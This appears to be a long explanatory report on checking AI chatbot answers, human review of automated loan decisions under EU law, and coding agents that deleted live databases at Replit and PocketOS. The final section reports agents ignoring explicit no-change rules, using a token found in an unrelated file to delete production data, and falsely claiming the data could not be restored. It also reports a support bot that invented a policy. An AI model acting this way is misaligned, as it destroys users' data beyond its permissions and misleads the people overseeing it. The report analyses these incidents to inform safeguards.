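They defend the low approval rate by arguing that a false approval does more harm in a regulated industry than a delay. The chatbot can revise an answer that fails, or an employee can take over. In a test on policies from six businesses, three rounds of automatic revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, as judged by the system itself.

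The benchmark used rules that nobody had corrected by hand. For Ryanair's policy, several hours of human review raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. The test was small, and the reviewers had already used some of its cases while correcting the rules.

A single accuracy figure is of little use for judging a check on a chatbot's answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 200 are wrong and 9,800 are correct. A check that catches 99% of the wrong answers and passes 99% of the correct ones would miss two errors and hold back 296 answers, of which 98, or about a third, would be correct.

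If "99% accurate" means only that 99% of the check's verdicts are right, the check makes 100 mistakes. All 100 could be approvals of wrong answers, in which case half of the wrong answers would reach customers. A check that approved every answer would be 98% accurate by this measure.

At the rates An and colleagues measured, the check would let through about four wrong answers and withhold some 8,300 correct ones. Real traffic could give different results, partly because An and colleagues produced many of the benchmark's wrong answers mechanically, by removing or altering conditions in correct answers.

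### How a logic check can fail

The solver is deterministic, but language models write the statements it tests. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a basic tension between probabilistic models and the guarantees people want from formal logic. If a model leaves out "already travelled" when it translates the chatbot's reply, the solver reaches a valid result about a statement the chatbot didn't make. Requiring three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals in the benchmark from 27 to 10, but this check cannot catch a mistake that all three models make.

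The encoded rules can also be wrong or out of date. Under Ryanair's policy, passengers who miss a flight that operated generally get no refund, but there are several exceptions listed elsewhere, including one for people denied boarding. The automatic encoding turned this general statement into a rule without exceptions. Staff can correct such a rule, but they must also update it when the policy changes. Companies deploy a fixed version of the encoded policy, so if Air Canada began to accept late requests, the old version would reject correct answers until someone replaced it.

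Even when the rules are correct, the check covers only what the variables describe. In AWS's example, a student says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether the note is genuine, the check may find the statement valid.

An answer can also follow from the rules and still mislead. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that logic checks miss such answers because people draw conclusions that formal logic does not. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer, "You can apply before you travel or within 90 days afterwards." In logic, "A or B" is true whenever A is true, so a rule that allows applications before travel is enough to make the sentence valid. A customer would take it to mean that both options are open, which is the mistake Moffatt made.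 Chan and colleagues recommend using a language model to look for misleading readings after the logic check, which brings back a probabilistic judge but for a task that the solver cannot do.

### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025 customers of the coding tool Cursor were logged out when they switched between devices. One asked customer support why and got an email from "Sam", an AI system, saying that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. No such policy existed. The story spread among developers, and some users reported cancelling their subscriptions, as Goldman (2025) recounts in *A customer support AI went rogue*.

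Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologised and confirmed that customers could use several machines. A software fault on slow connections seems to have caused the logouts. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that the company refunded the user who raised the problem and began to label AI-written support emails. Such labels warn customers to be careful but do not make the answers more accurate.

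Air Canada had a written rule that contradicted its chatbot, so a logic check could have returned "Invalid". Cursor had no rule about the number of devices. Its encoded policy might also have lacked a variable for devices, and then the check could not have tested Sam's claim. If Cursor's software had blocked only "Invalid" answers, the email would still have gone out. Requiring every claim in an answer to be "Valid" would have stopped the email, but also held back many correct answers.

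### Scripted steps in customer-service agents

A company can also leave fewer decisions to the model. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, has moved in this direction with Agentforce, its platform for building agents. Around the end of 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice-president, as saying, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." She cited the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. Cygnus Alpha gives a second-hand account of one such failure at the home security company Vivint, whose agent sometimes failed to send customers a satisfaction survey despite clear instructions to send one after every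 interaction.

Salesforce denied that it had lost trust in the models. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of its AI business, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the model alone had never been enough, and that "90% consistency is not okay" in fields such as finance and healthcare.

The company's remedy is Agent Script, a language in which developers write some of an agent's steps as code and others as instructions to the model. It was in a pilot in October 2025 (Winkelmeyer, 2025) and became generally available in February 2026. Shrivastava (2026) explains in *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals* that a step written as code, such as verifying a customer's identity before sharing order details, does not depend on the model following an instruction.

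In Salesforce's example of a bank transfer, a script collects the account numbers and the amount, then checks the transfer limit and the balance. A variable called *validation_passed* starts as false and becomes true only when every check succeeds. Until then, the platform leaves the transfer tool off the list it gives the model, so the model cannot use the tool, whatever the customer writes. The script also fills in the accounts and the amount from stored values, so the model cannot change them. CaMeL and policy engines also enforce rules on tool calls from outside the model.

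For a bereavement fare, a script could look up the travel dates and offer the refund form only to customers who still qualify. The model would still write the reply and could describe the rule wrongly, so the company would need to check the reply as well.

Scripts can fail too. Salesforce warns developers not to let the model set a variable like *validation_passed*, because the check would then depend on the model. It also documents that the platform skips code placed after the model's turn if the model decides to show the customer an action's result that the developer has marked for direct display. Salesforce advises developers to move essential checks to the start of the next stage.

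Salesforce has since extended what its agents do on their own. Tredger (2026) reports in *Salesforce deploys new AI agents amid rising AI adoption* that the company presented seven ready-made agents in September 2026, including a customer help agent called Casey. Rijo (2026) reports in *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* that six were generally available and that an outbound sales agent was to stay in a pilot until November. Salesforce also introduced software that lets an agent pursue a goal for weeks.

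## The SCHUFA ruling and decisions that a human only signs

Companies often put an employee between a model's recommendation and the person it affects. For example, a bank's software scores a loan application, and a loan officer then grants or refuses the loan. The officer is there to catch the model's mistakes. In the European Union, the officer's involvement can also change which legal rules apply, because EU law restricts decisions that software makes alone. An officer who signs whatever the software recommends neither catches mistakes nor changes which rules apply. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on a case in which a bank had refused a loan, relying heavily on a credit score calculated by another company.

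### What Article 22 restricts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job can be such a decision. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of someone's data to assess or predict, for example, their finances or performance at work.

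A company may still decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

Article 22 does not apply if a person genuinely makes the decision. When a company relies on a contract or consent to let software decide, it needs someone who can reconsider the result afterwards.

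In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities rejected the idea that a company can avoid Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by having an employee confirm every refusal. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The London barristers' chambers Cloisters, in *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, wrote that the word "solely" had long been a concern. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, also defines an automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and links Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber.

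### The score that decided a loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells banks and other businesses scores predicting how likely a person is to pay what they owe. A bank received SCHUFA's information about a woman, called OQ in the court papers, and then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

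The data protection authority of the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the conditions in Article 22 to SCHUFA's credit scoring. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, and scoring people in this way is profiling. To establish that the score significantly affected OQ, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that lenders draw "strongly" on the score and that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when it is low. They concluded that a credit agency takes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which another company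 draws strongly to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection, an argument that Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal scholarship site, examines in detail. The GDPR entitles people who are subject to automated decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could have claimed this information from the bank but not from SCHUFA, and a bank that buys a score generally does not know how the agency calculated it.

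The GDPR still permits credit scoring under certain conditions, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling. These conditions are the exceptions in Article 22. A German statute on scoring might have provided one of them, but the judges seriously doubted that the statute was compatible with the GDPR and left the question to the Wiesbaden court.

### What the ruling means for a company with a human reviewer

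Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, and not just the lender, must now comply with Article 22. The same could apply to a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, if employers reject nearly everyone the software ranks low. That would extend the ruling, which dealt only with credit scores, but the court's reasoning about reliance would fit.

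*SCHUFA case*, a commentary by the law firm TLT, describes the ruling's potential effects on both credit agencies and lenders as significant. A bank that keeps a loan officer at the end of the process can no longer assume that the officer's signature takes the process outside Article 22. If the officer almost always follows the score, the automated decision may have happened before the officer sees the file.

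The judges gave no percentage above which reliance becomes "strong". Suppose a bank's officers refuse 990 of 1,000 applicants whose scores fall below a threshold, which looks like refusal "in almost all cases". The bank might reply that the score is accurate and that its officers agreed with it after studying each file. The 99% figure cannot show whether they studied the files, because officers who accepted the score without reading them could produce the same figure. The bank would need other evidence, such as how long officers spent on each file, what information they had that the software lacked, and whether they could approve a low-scoring applicant without a manager's permission.

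### Has Article 22 changed?

As of early December 2026, Article 22 still has its original wording. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The new text would have listed the cases in which a company may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member state governments seem to have had doubts too, since their first compromise text in the Council of the EU appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

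The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, retains a smaller change. It keeps the right but clarifies the exception for contracts, so that a company could automate a decision even if a human could have made it. At present, a bank that employs loan officers may struggle to show that automation is "necessary" for a loan contract. The clarification would give the bank less reason to keep a token signature, because it could more easily admit that the software decides and offer human review to anyone who contests the result.

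The change is some way from becoming law. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February. The final negotiations can begin only after that, as White points out in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

### What the AI Act requires of the reviewer

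The GDPR does not describe in any detail what a human reviewer must be able to do. The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, is more specific. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness and those that screen job applicants. Under its Article 14, the company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

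- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 14 mentions it particularly for systems that give information or recommendations to human decision-makers. A credit score shown to a loan officer fits that description. Unlike approval fatigue, automation bias can affect a reviewer on the first case of the day.

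Article 26 of the same law also requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A loan officer may have the power on paper to override a low score. But if the officer can refuse the applicant alone and needs a manager's signature to approve, following the score takes less effort and carries less risk for the officer.

Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The provision on automation bias requires only that reviewers can remain aware of it, and a company could train its staff on the subject without checking whether their decisions improved.

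These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The National Law Review counts systems for employment and credit assessment among the stand-alone high-risk systems, for which the new date is 2 December 2027. Until then, a European bank's main legal reason to care whether its loan officers really decide is Article 22, which has applied since 2018.

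### Do reviewers correct a biased recommendation?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some got advice from a system built to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated. The researchers then held interviews and workshops to find out why people had decided as they did.

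Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it, partly because participants had their own biases. In the interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. The centre's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

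Oversight in a real bank could be better or worse than in the experiment, because a loan officer may know the customer but may also have a manager who expects fast decisions. The participants did have relevant professional experience, so inexperience is a less likely explanation for the result.

The finding also shows why a company should not judge its reviewers by how often they disagree with the model. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations to accept or refuse, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who overrides 10% of them without being able to tell which are wrong will correct five wrong recommendations and reverse 95 correct ones, raising the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 140. Because there are 19 correct recommendations for each wrong one, a reviewer reduces errors only if they are more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one.

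Even a careful reviewer cannot detect some errors by checking applications one at a time. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 50% of equally creditworthy women. For every 1,000 women who apply, about 100 miss out on a loan that they would have received at the men's rate. Each refusal may have a plausible reason, such as a short credit history, so someone has to compare the outcomes of many applications to find the pattern. In addition to human oversight, the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and test the system's accuracy.

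### How US bank supervisors check the model

American bank supervisors have concentrated on checking the model itself. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on model risk. Model risk is the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a model that is wrong or uses one for the wrong purpose. The guidance covered all kinds of quantitative models, from credit scores to estimates of recession losses.

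SR 11-7 called for independent validation. People who had neither built the model nor depended on it for their work were to examine its design and data and compare its predictions with what happened. The guidance called this "effective challenge", and it required people with enough expertise to find the model's weaknesses and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed.

Banks were also expected to limit how they used a model. A credit score built on data from salaried employees may work badly for the self-employed, so a bank might exclude them or require more evidence. Banks were to keep monitoring each model after it went into use, because customers and economic conditions change, and to review it at least once a year.

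A validator sees thousands of outcomes together and can catch patterns that a loan officer misses. The loan officer can catch an error about one applicant's circumstances, which a validator would not notice when checking the model's average accuracy.

On 17 April 2026, the supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a third bank supervisor, joined in issuing it. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as stating that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The supervisors now ask banks to fit their controls to their size, complexity and model risk. They also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according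 to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The new guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI. Supervisors left these models out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's bulletin, quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes. It therefore applies to a conventional statistical score that a bank uses to assess borrowers, but not to an agent that reads applicants' bank statements and recommends a decision, even though the agent's output is harder to predict.

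Such agents still fall under supervisors' general expectations for risk management and governance at banks, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The supervisors plan to ask for comments on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. For now, a bank that wants an independent check on an agent has to work out for itself what that check should involve. It could borrow the methods of SR 11-7, but comparing predictions with outcomes is easier for a credit score than for an agent that may take different steps each time.

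### What a reviewer still adds

Human review still has value when it detects bias poorly, because it serves other purposes. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the AI Act, links it to accountability and empathy as well as to protection from discrimination. A person can explain a refusal to the applicant and take responsibility for it.

The argument from accountability is weaker than it appears, because a company can be responsible for what its software does without any employee's approval, as Air Canada was for its chatbot. The reviewer's signature adds a named person whom the applicant, a manager or a court can question, but this helps only if the reviewer could have decided otherwise. If a bank gives its officers two minutes per file and discourages them from overriding the score, the signature mainly lets the bank blame the officer.

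Human judgement is more useful in cases that the model's data describe poorly. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, examined how people and automated systems share lending decisions and called human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. For example, if an applicant's income has fallen because of parental leave, the score may reflect only the lower income, but a loan officer can ask her when she will return to work.

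An appeal brings in this kind of information because the applicant explains what the first decision missed. The reviewer can then weigh that explanation against the score instead of guessing whether the score is right. Appeals are also fewer than applications, so a bank can spend an hour on each. But they reach only the people who complain, and an applicant who does not know why the bank refused her may not know what to contest. OQ was in this position when SCHUFA withheld the factors behind her score. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An agency that invokes trade secrets must now submit the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's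 right to an explanation.

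## Replit, PocketOS and agents that deleted live databases

A person can reconsider a rejected loan application but may be unable to restore data that an agent has deleted. In July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted the live databases of two small businesses. Both agents had been given written instructions not to make destructive or unrequested changes. Both businesses eventually recovered their data.

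### Replit and a code freeze stated in words

Replit is an online platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app this way. He declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything, and by SaaStr's count he gave eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept making changes and deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and about as many companies.

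The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent could still write to the database, and SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. Replit apps at the time used a single database for both development and live customers, though Lemkin had assumed there were two.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback feature that covered database changes, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. The agent had no access to that documentation, according to SaaStr, so it may have produced a plausible answer without any basis. Lemkin told Fortune that he now knew to challenge such statements. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, still describes the data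 loss as permanent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within days he announced separate development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but change nothing. Replit now gives its agent write access only to the development database. The agent reads live data from a read-only copy, so it cannot alter the production database even if it ignores its instructions.

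An agent can still delete live data indirectly. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies changes in the development database's structure to the production database, so if the agent has removed a column in development, the live data in that column is deleted. Replit flags such changes, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval, but the user still has to read the warning. If the agent has renamed a column and the user does not confirm that it is a rename, the column's data is lost.

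### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its live database on a volume (a virtual disk) hosted by Railway, a cloud company. On Saturday 25 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, posted an account on X of an AI agent deleting the company's data, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He dated the deletion to the afternoon of Friday 24 April. Some reports give the date as Saturday, including *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

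Crane describes the following sequence:

1. Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes.
2. It met a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details did not match, and set out to fix this by deleting a Railway volume.
3. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that a program sends with a request to show that it has permission. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
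4. It sent Railway one request, *volumeDelete*, with the token and the ID of a volume. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production data.

The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume. The newest backup Crane could still use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old backup and began reconstructing three months of reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the missing data.

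On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. PocketOS had been without its current data for about two days after the deletion.

### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Crane wrote that users could not limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was "effectively root", with unlimited rights. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, gave the company's reply in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He listed four kinds of credential: those for a whole account, a single workspace or a single project, and those that a user grants to an outside application. The token on PocketOS's machine was the widest kind. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice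 obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work needed.

Railway's documentation supports Abdelwahab on this point. In January 2026, before the incident, the *Public API Reference* already described a project token limited to one environment of one project. But Crane was right about operations. Even in December 2026, Railway's *Public API* listed no token that could manage domains but not delete volumes.

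They also differed on the backups. Railway says it keeps "disaster backups" of customers' data at another site, whether or not the customer has set up backups. According to Abdelwahab, the old API route that the agent used also deleted the entries for the backups, so they looked unavailable in the dashboard where customers manage their systems. Crane's report that the backups were gone was therefore a fair reading of what he could see, and it matched Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway's *Backups* still carried this warning in December. Railway's statements suggest, but don't quite confirm, that the recovered data came from the off-site copies.

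Railway already knew that its API deleted volumes immediately. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume through the same request and asked whether Railway had a copy (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups. The employee may not have known about them, or Railway may not normally have used them to correct customers' mistakes.

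Crane, who had lost data and was consulting lawyers, and Railway, which had a hosting business to protect, both had reasons to present the case as they did. When Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) confirmed the recovery, the reporter had found no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### The controls that could have stopped the deletion

Six controls bear on what happened at PocketOS:

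| Control | Did it exist on 24 April? | Did it hold? | Would it have been enough alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Yes | No | Only if the model had followed it |
| Token scope | Yes, but PocketOS's token had the widest scope | No | Yes, with a token for staging only |
| Separate environments | Yes | No | Yes, if no production credential had been within reach |
| Confirmation | In the dashboard, not in the API | The agent bypassed it | Yes, if a person had to give it and paid attention |
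| Delayed deletion | In the dashboard, not in the API | The agent bypassed it | Yes, it would have made the loss reversible |
| Off-site backup | Yes, at Railway | Yes | Yes, but the recovery took two days |

The written rule was narrower than coverage of the incident implied. The agent later quoted an instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. Crane says the quotation fits both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own rules for the project. A broader rule might have stopped the agent, but the agent is probabilistic and could still have broken it. If a company's agents carry out 200 tasks a day and break such a rule in one task out of 10,000, the company should expect a violation about every 50 days, and a single violation can delete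 the whole database.

The token gave the agent far more access than PocketOS had intended, but a narrower Railway token might not have prevented the deletion either. If the domains belonged to the live service, PocketOS would have needed a project token for production, and nothing in Railway's documented scopes would have stopped that token from deleting the production volume. It would only have kept the agent out of the company's other projects and environments. To rule out the deletion, Railway would have had to offer a token limited to domain operations, or PocketOS would have had to keep production tokens off the machine where the agent worked.

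PocketOS had separate environments, which Lemkin's app lacked. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's environments keep an action in one from affecting another, but a token for the whole account works in all of them. The request identified a volume by its ID and did not name an environment. A company therefore has to separate its credentials as well as its databases. In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had since made the same mistake, taking a developer's production environment for a test one and destroying the database. Backups saved only part of the data.

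Railway's dashboard required confirmation before a deletion, but its API did not, because companies use the API for scripts that run unattended. Requiring the caller to type the volume's name would do little, since an agent can type it too. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a code sent to a person's phone. This would have worked if the person had read the message before agreeing, but people do that less reliably when they get frequent requests from an agent. Cursor can also require its user's approval before running a command, but Crane does not say whether PocketOS had turned that setting on.

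### Delayed deletion

When a customer deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway marked it for deletion, kept the data for 48 hours and emailed a link for restoring it. This safeguard, often called a soft delete, did not cover the API until after the incident. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the extension on 1 May and gave the PocketOS deletion as the reason. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that a system must check every access applies here, because Railway built the safeguard when automated scripts had already been in use for years, but left the API as a way around it.

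*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that have to change course during a task, gives a precise definition of what the delay achieves. An action *a* is reversible if there is another action *a*⁻¹ that cancels its effect on the outside world:

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

The formula means that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. An immediate deletion has no inverse, because nobody can reconstruct the data from the empty disk. With a soft delete, "restore" is the inverse for 48 hours. Railway thus made the same request reversible without changing the agent that sends it. The delay alone would have saved PocketOS, since Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes.

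The 48-hour delay works only if someone notices the deletion in time, so it doesn't help if an agent deletes a volume on Friday afternoon and nobody looks until Monday. It also covers only the operation it was built for. *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) describes how a customer lost a production database in May 2026 after replacing its volume. The reply on Railway's forum distinguished deleted volumes, which have the grace period, from wiped ones, which seem not to. An agent connected to the database can also delete every row without deleting the volume.

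The delay also causes problems for customers. One could not redeploy a service because the old volume still counted towards the storage limit, as an anonymous user wrote in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*. Another deleted the same volume five times because it stayed in the list and the success message did not mention the 48-hour delay, according to *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. An agent could misread the message in the same way and try a more drastic method.

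Software companies cannot undo many of the actions that agents take. *Parallax* (2026) proposes an agent system that saves its state before any destructive step so that it can roll back. The paper acknowledges that this fails for effects outside the system's control, such as a sent email, and recommends human approval for those. In the PocketOS case, Railway could restore the bookings, but the rental companies had already spent a Saturday morning without them.

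There is little research on undoing what an agent has done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. Some of those 27 cover systems that can only correct the agent's own stored facts, so even fewer offer a way to undo a payment or a deletion.

### Off-site backups

Only one of the six controls, an off-site backup, worked, and nothing in Crane's post suggests he knew it existed. He suspected that Railway might have no way to recover the data. He asked for providers to publish recovery commitments, which would at least let customers know what they can count on.

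Customers can prepare to recover deleted data without depending on the provider. Railway says that volume backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume, for which it recommends logical dumps. A logical dump is a file containing the database's contents, which the customer can store with another company. If PocketOS had made one every night and kept it where the agent's credentials did not reach, it could have restored everything except the last day's changes without Railway's help. Keeping the dumps out of the agent's reach matters as much as making them regularly, since an agent that finds a token for the hosting company may also find one for the backup store.

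Files on an ordinary computer often have neither a delay before deletion nor an off-site copy. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes another reported case, in which an agent with access to a production server erased months of editing.

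### Delegated and short-lived credentials

PocketOS's token was a bearer credential, so Railway accepted it from anyone who presented it. Railway could not tell the agent from the domain script that PocketOS had made the token for. The token was also long-lived, so the copy in the file still worked after the domain work was done.

A delegated credential is one that a user grants to a particular application for a stated range of access. The usual standard is OAuth, which also lies behind the "log in with" buttons on many websites. For an agent, it works roughly as follows:

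1. The agent's software sends the user to the service's login page in a browser.
2. The service shows what access the software is asking for.
3. The user picks the resources to share, for example one staging project.
4. The service issues a token that covers only those resources and expires soon.
5. The service checks the token at every request, and the user can withdraw it without changing any password.

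The agent never receives the user's password, and the service can record the agent's actions under the application's name. The token resembles the capabilities Hardy proposed for Tymshare's compiler, because it ties the right to act to what the user chose to hand over.

Railway offers such credentials through its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses workspaces and projects, and no token file is stored on the machine. Railway sets three levels of access, for viewers, members and administrators, but these limit operations less precisely than Crane wanted. A token cannot grant more access than the user's own role allows, even if the application requests it.

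Railway's access tokens expire after an hour, which mainly limits how long a stolen access token is useful. The expiry does not necessarily end an agent's access, because an application can also receive a refresh token and use it to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Railway's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when the user withdraws consent. According to its guide for agents, existing access tokens can take up to an hour to expire, but according to Railway's *Authorized Apps*, all tokens become invalid immediately.

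At PocketOS, a one-hour token for a domain change would probably have expired long before the agent found it. A token that the user had limited to staging would not have worked on production. But a short expiry time doesn't prevent mistakes made while the token is valid, and the deletion took only nine seconds. If the user had granted administrator access to the production project, the agent could have made the same request with a new token that the user had properly consented to.

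An agent can misuse a permitted tool, so Abdelwahab overstates when he writes that the MCP server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". The Cursor agent also did not need the server's tools, because it could run commands and call Railway's API directly with the token it had found. Installing the MCP server would not have removed that token from the disk. For coding agents on a user's own machine, Railway now recommends its command-line program, whose login command stores a session on that machine. This is convenient, but it again puts a credential where the agent may be able to read it.

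The service must also restrict each credential to its intended purpose. In October 2026 an attacker stole a Railway credential meant only for completing software builds, and an internal system accepted it for other requests (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, *Incident Report*, 2026).

### What the agent's "confession" is worth

Crane asked the agent afterward why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane called this a confession, and the word appeared in headlines. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* was more careful and advised readers to be skeptical of details that came from the chatbot.

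The model generated its reply after the event, from a conversation that included the failed action, the rules and an upset user's question. Given that text, a fluent apology listing the broken rules was likely whatever had caused the deletion. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a paper on models' explanations of themselves, points out that language models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. They may also give a coherent but misleading reason because it suits the person asking.

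According to Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model*, Lemkin had berated Replit's agent and told it to write an apology letter. In that exchange, the agent said it had "panicked" and committed a "catastrophic failure". Because the way a user asks can shape the answer, these statements are poor evidence that anything like panic took place.

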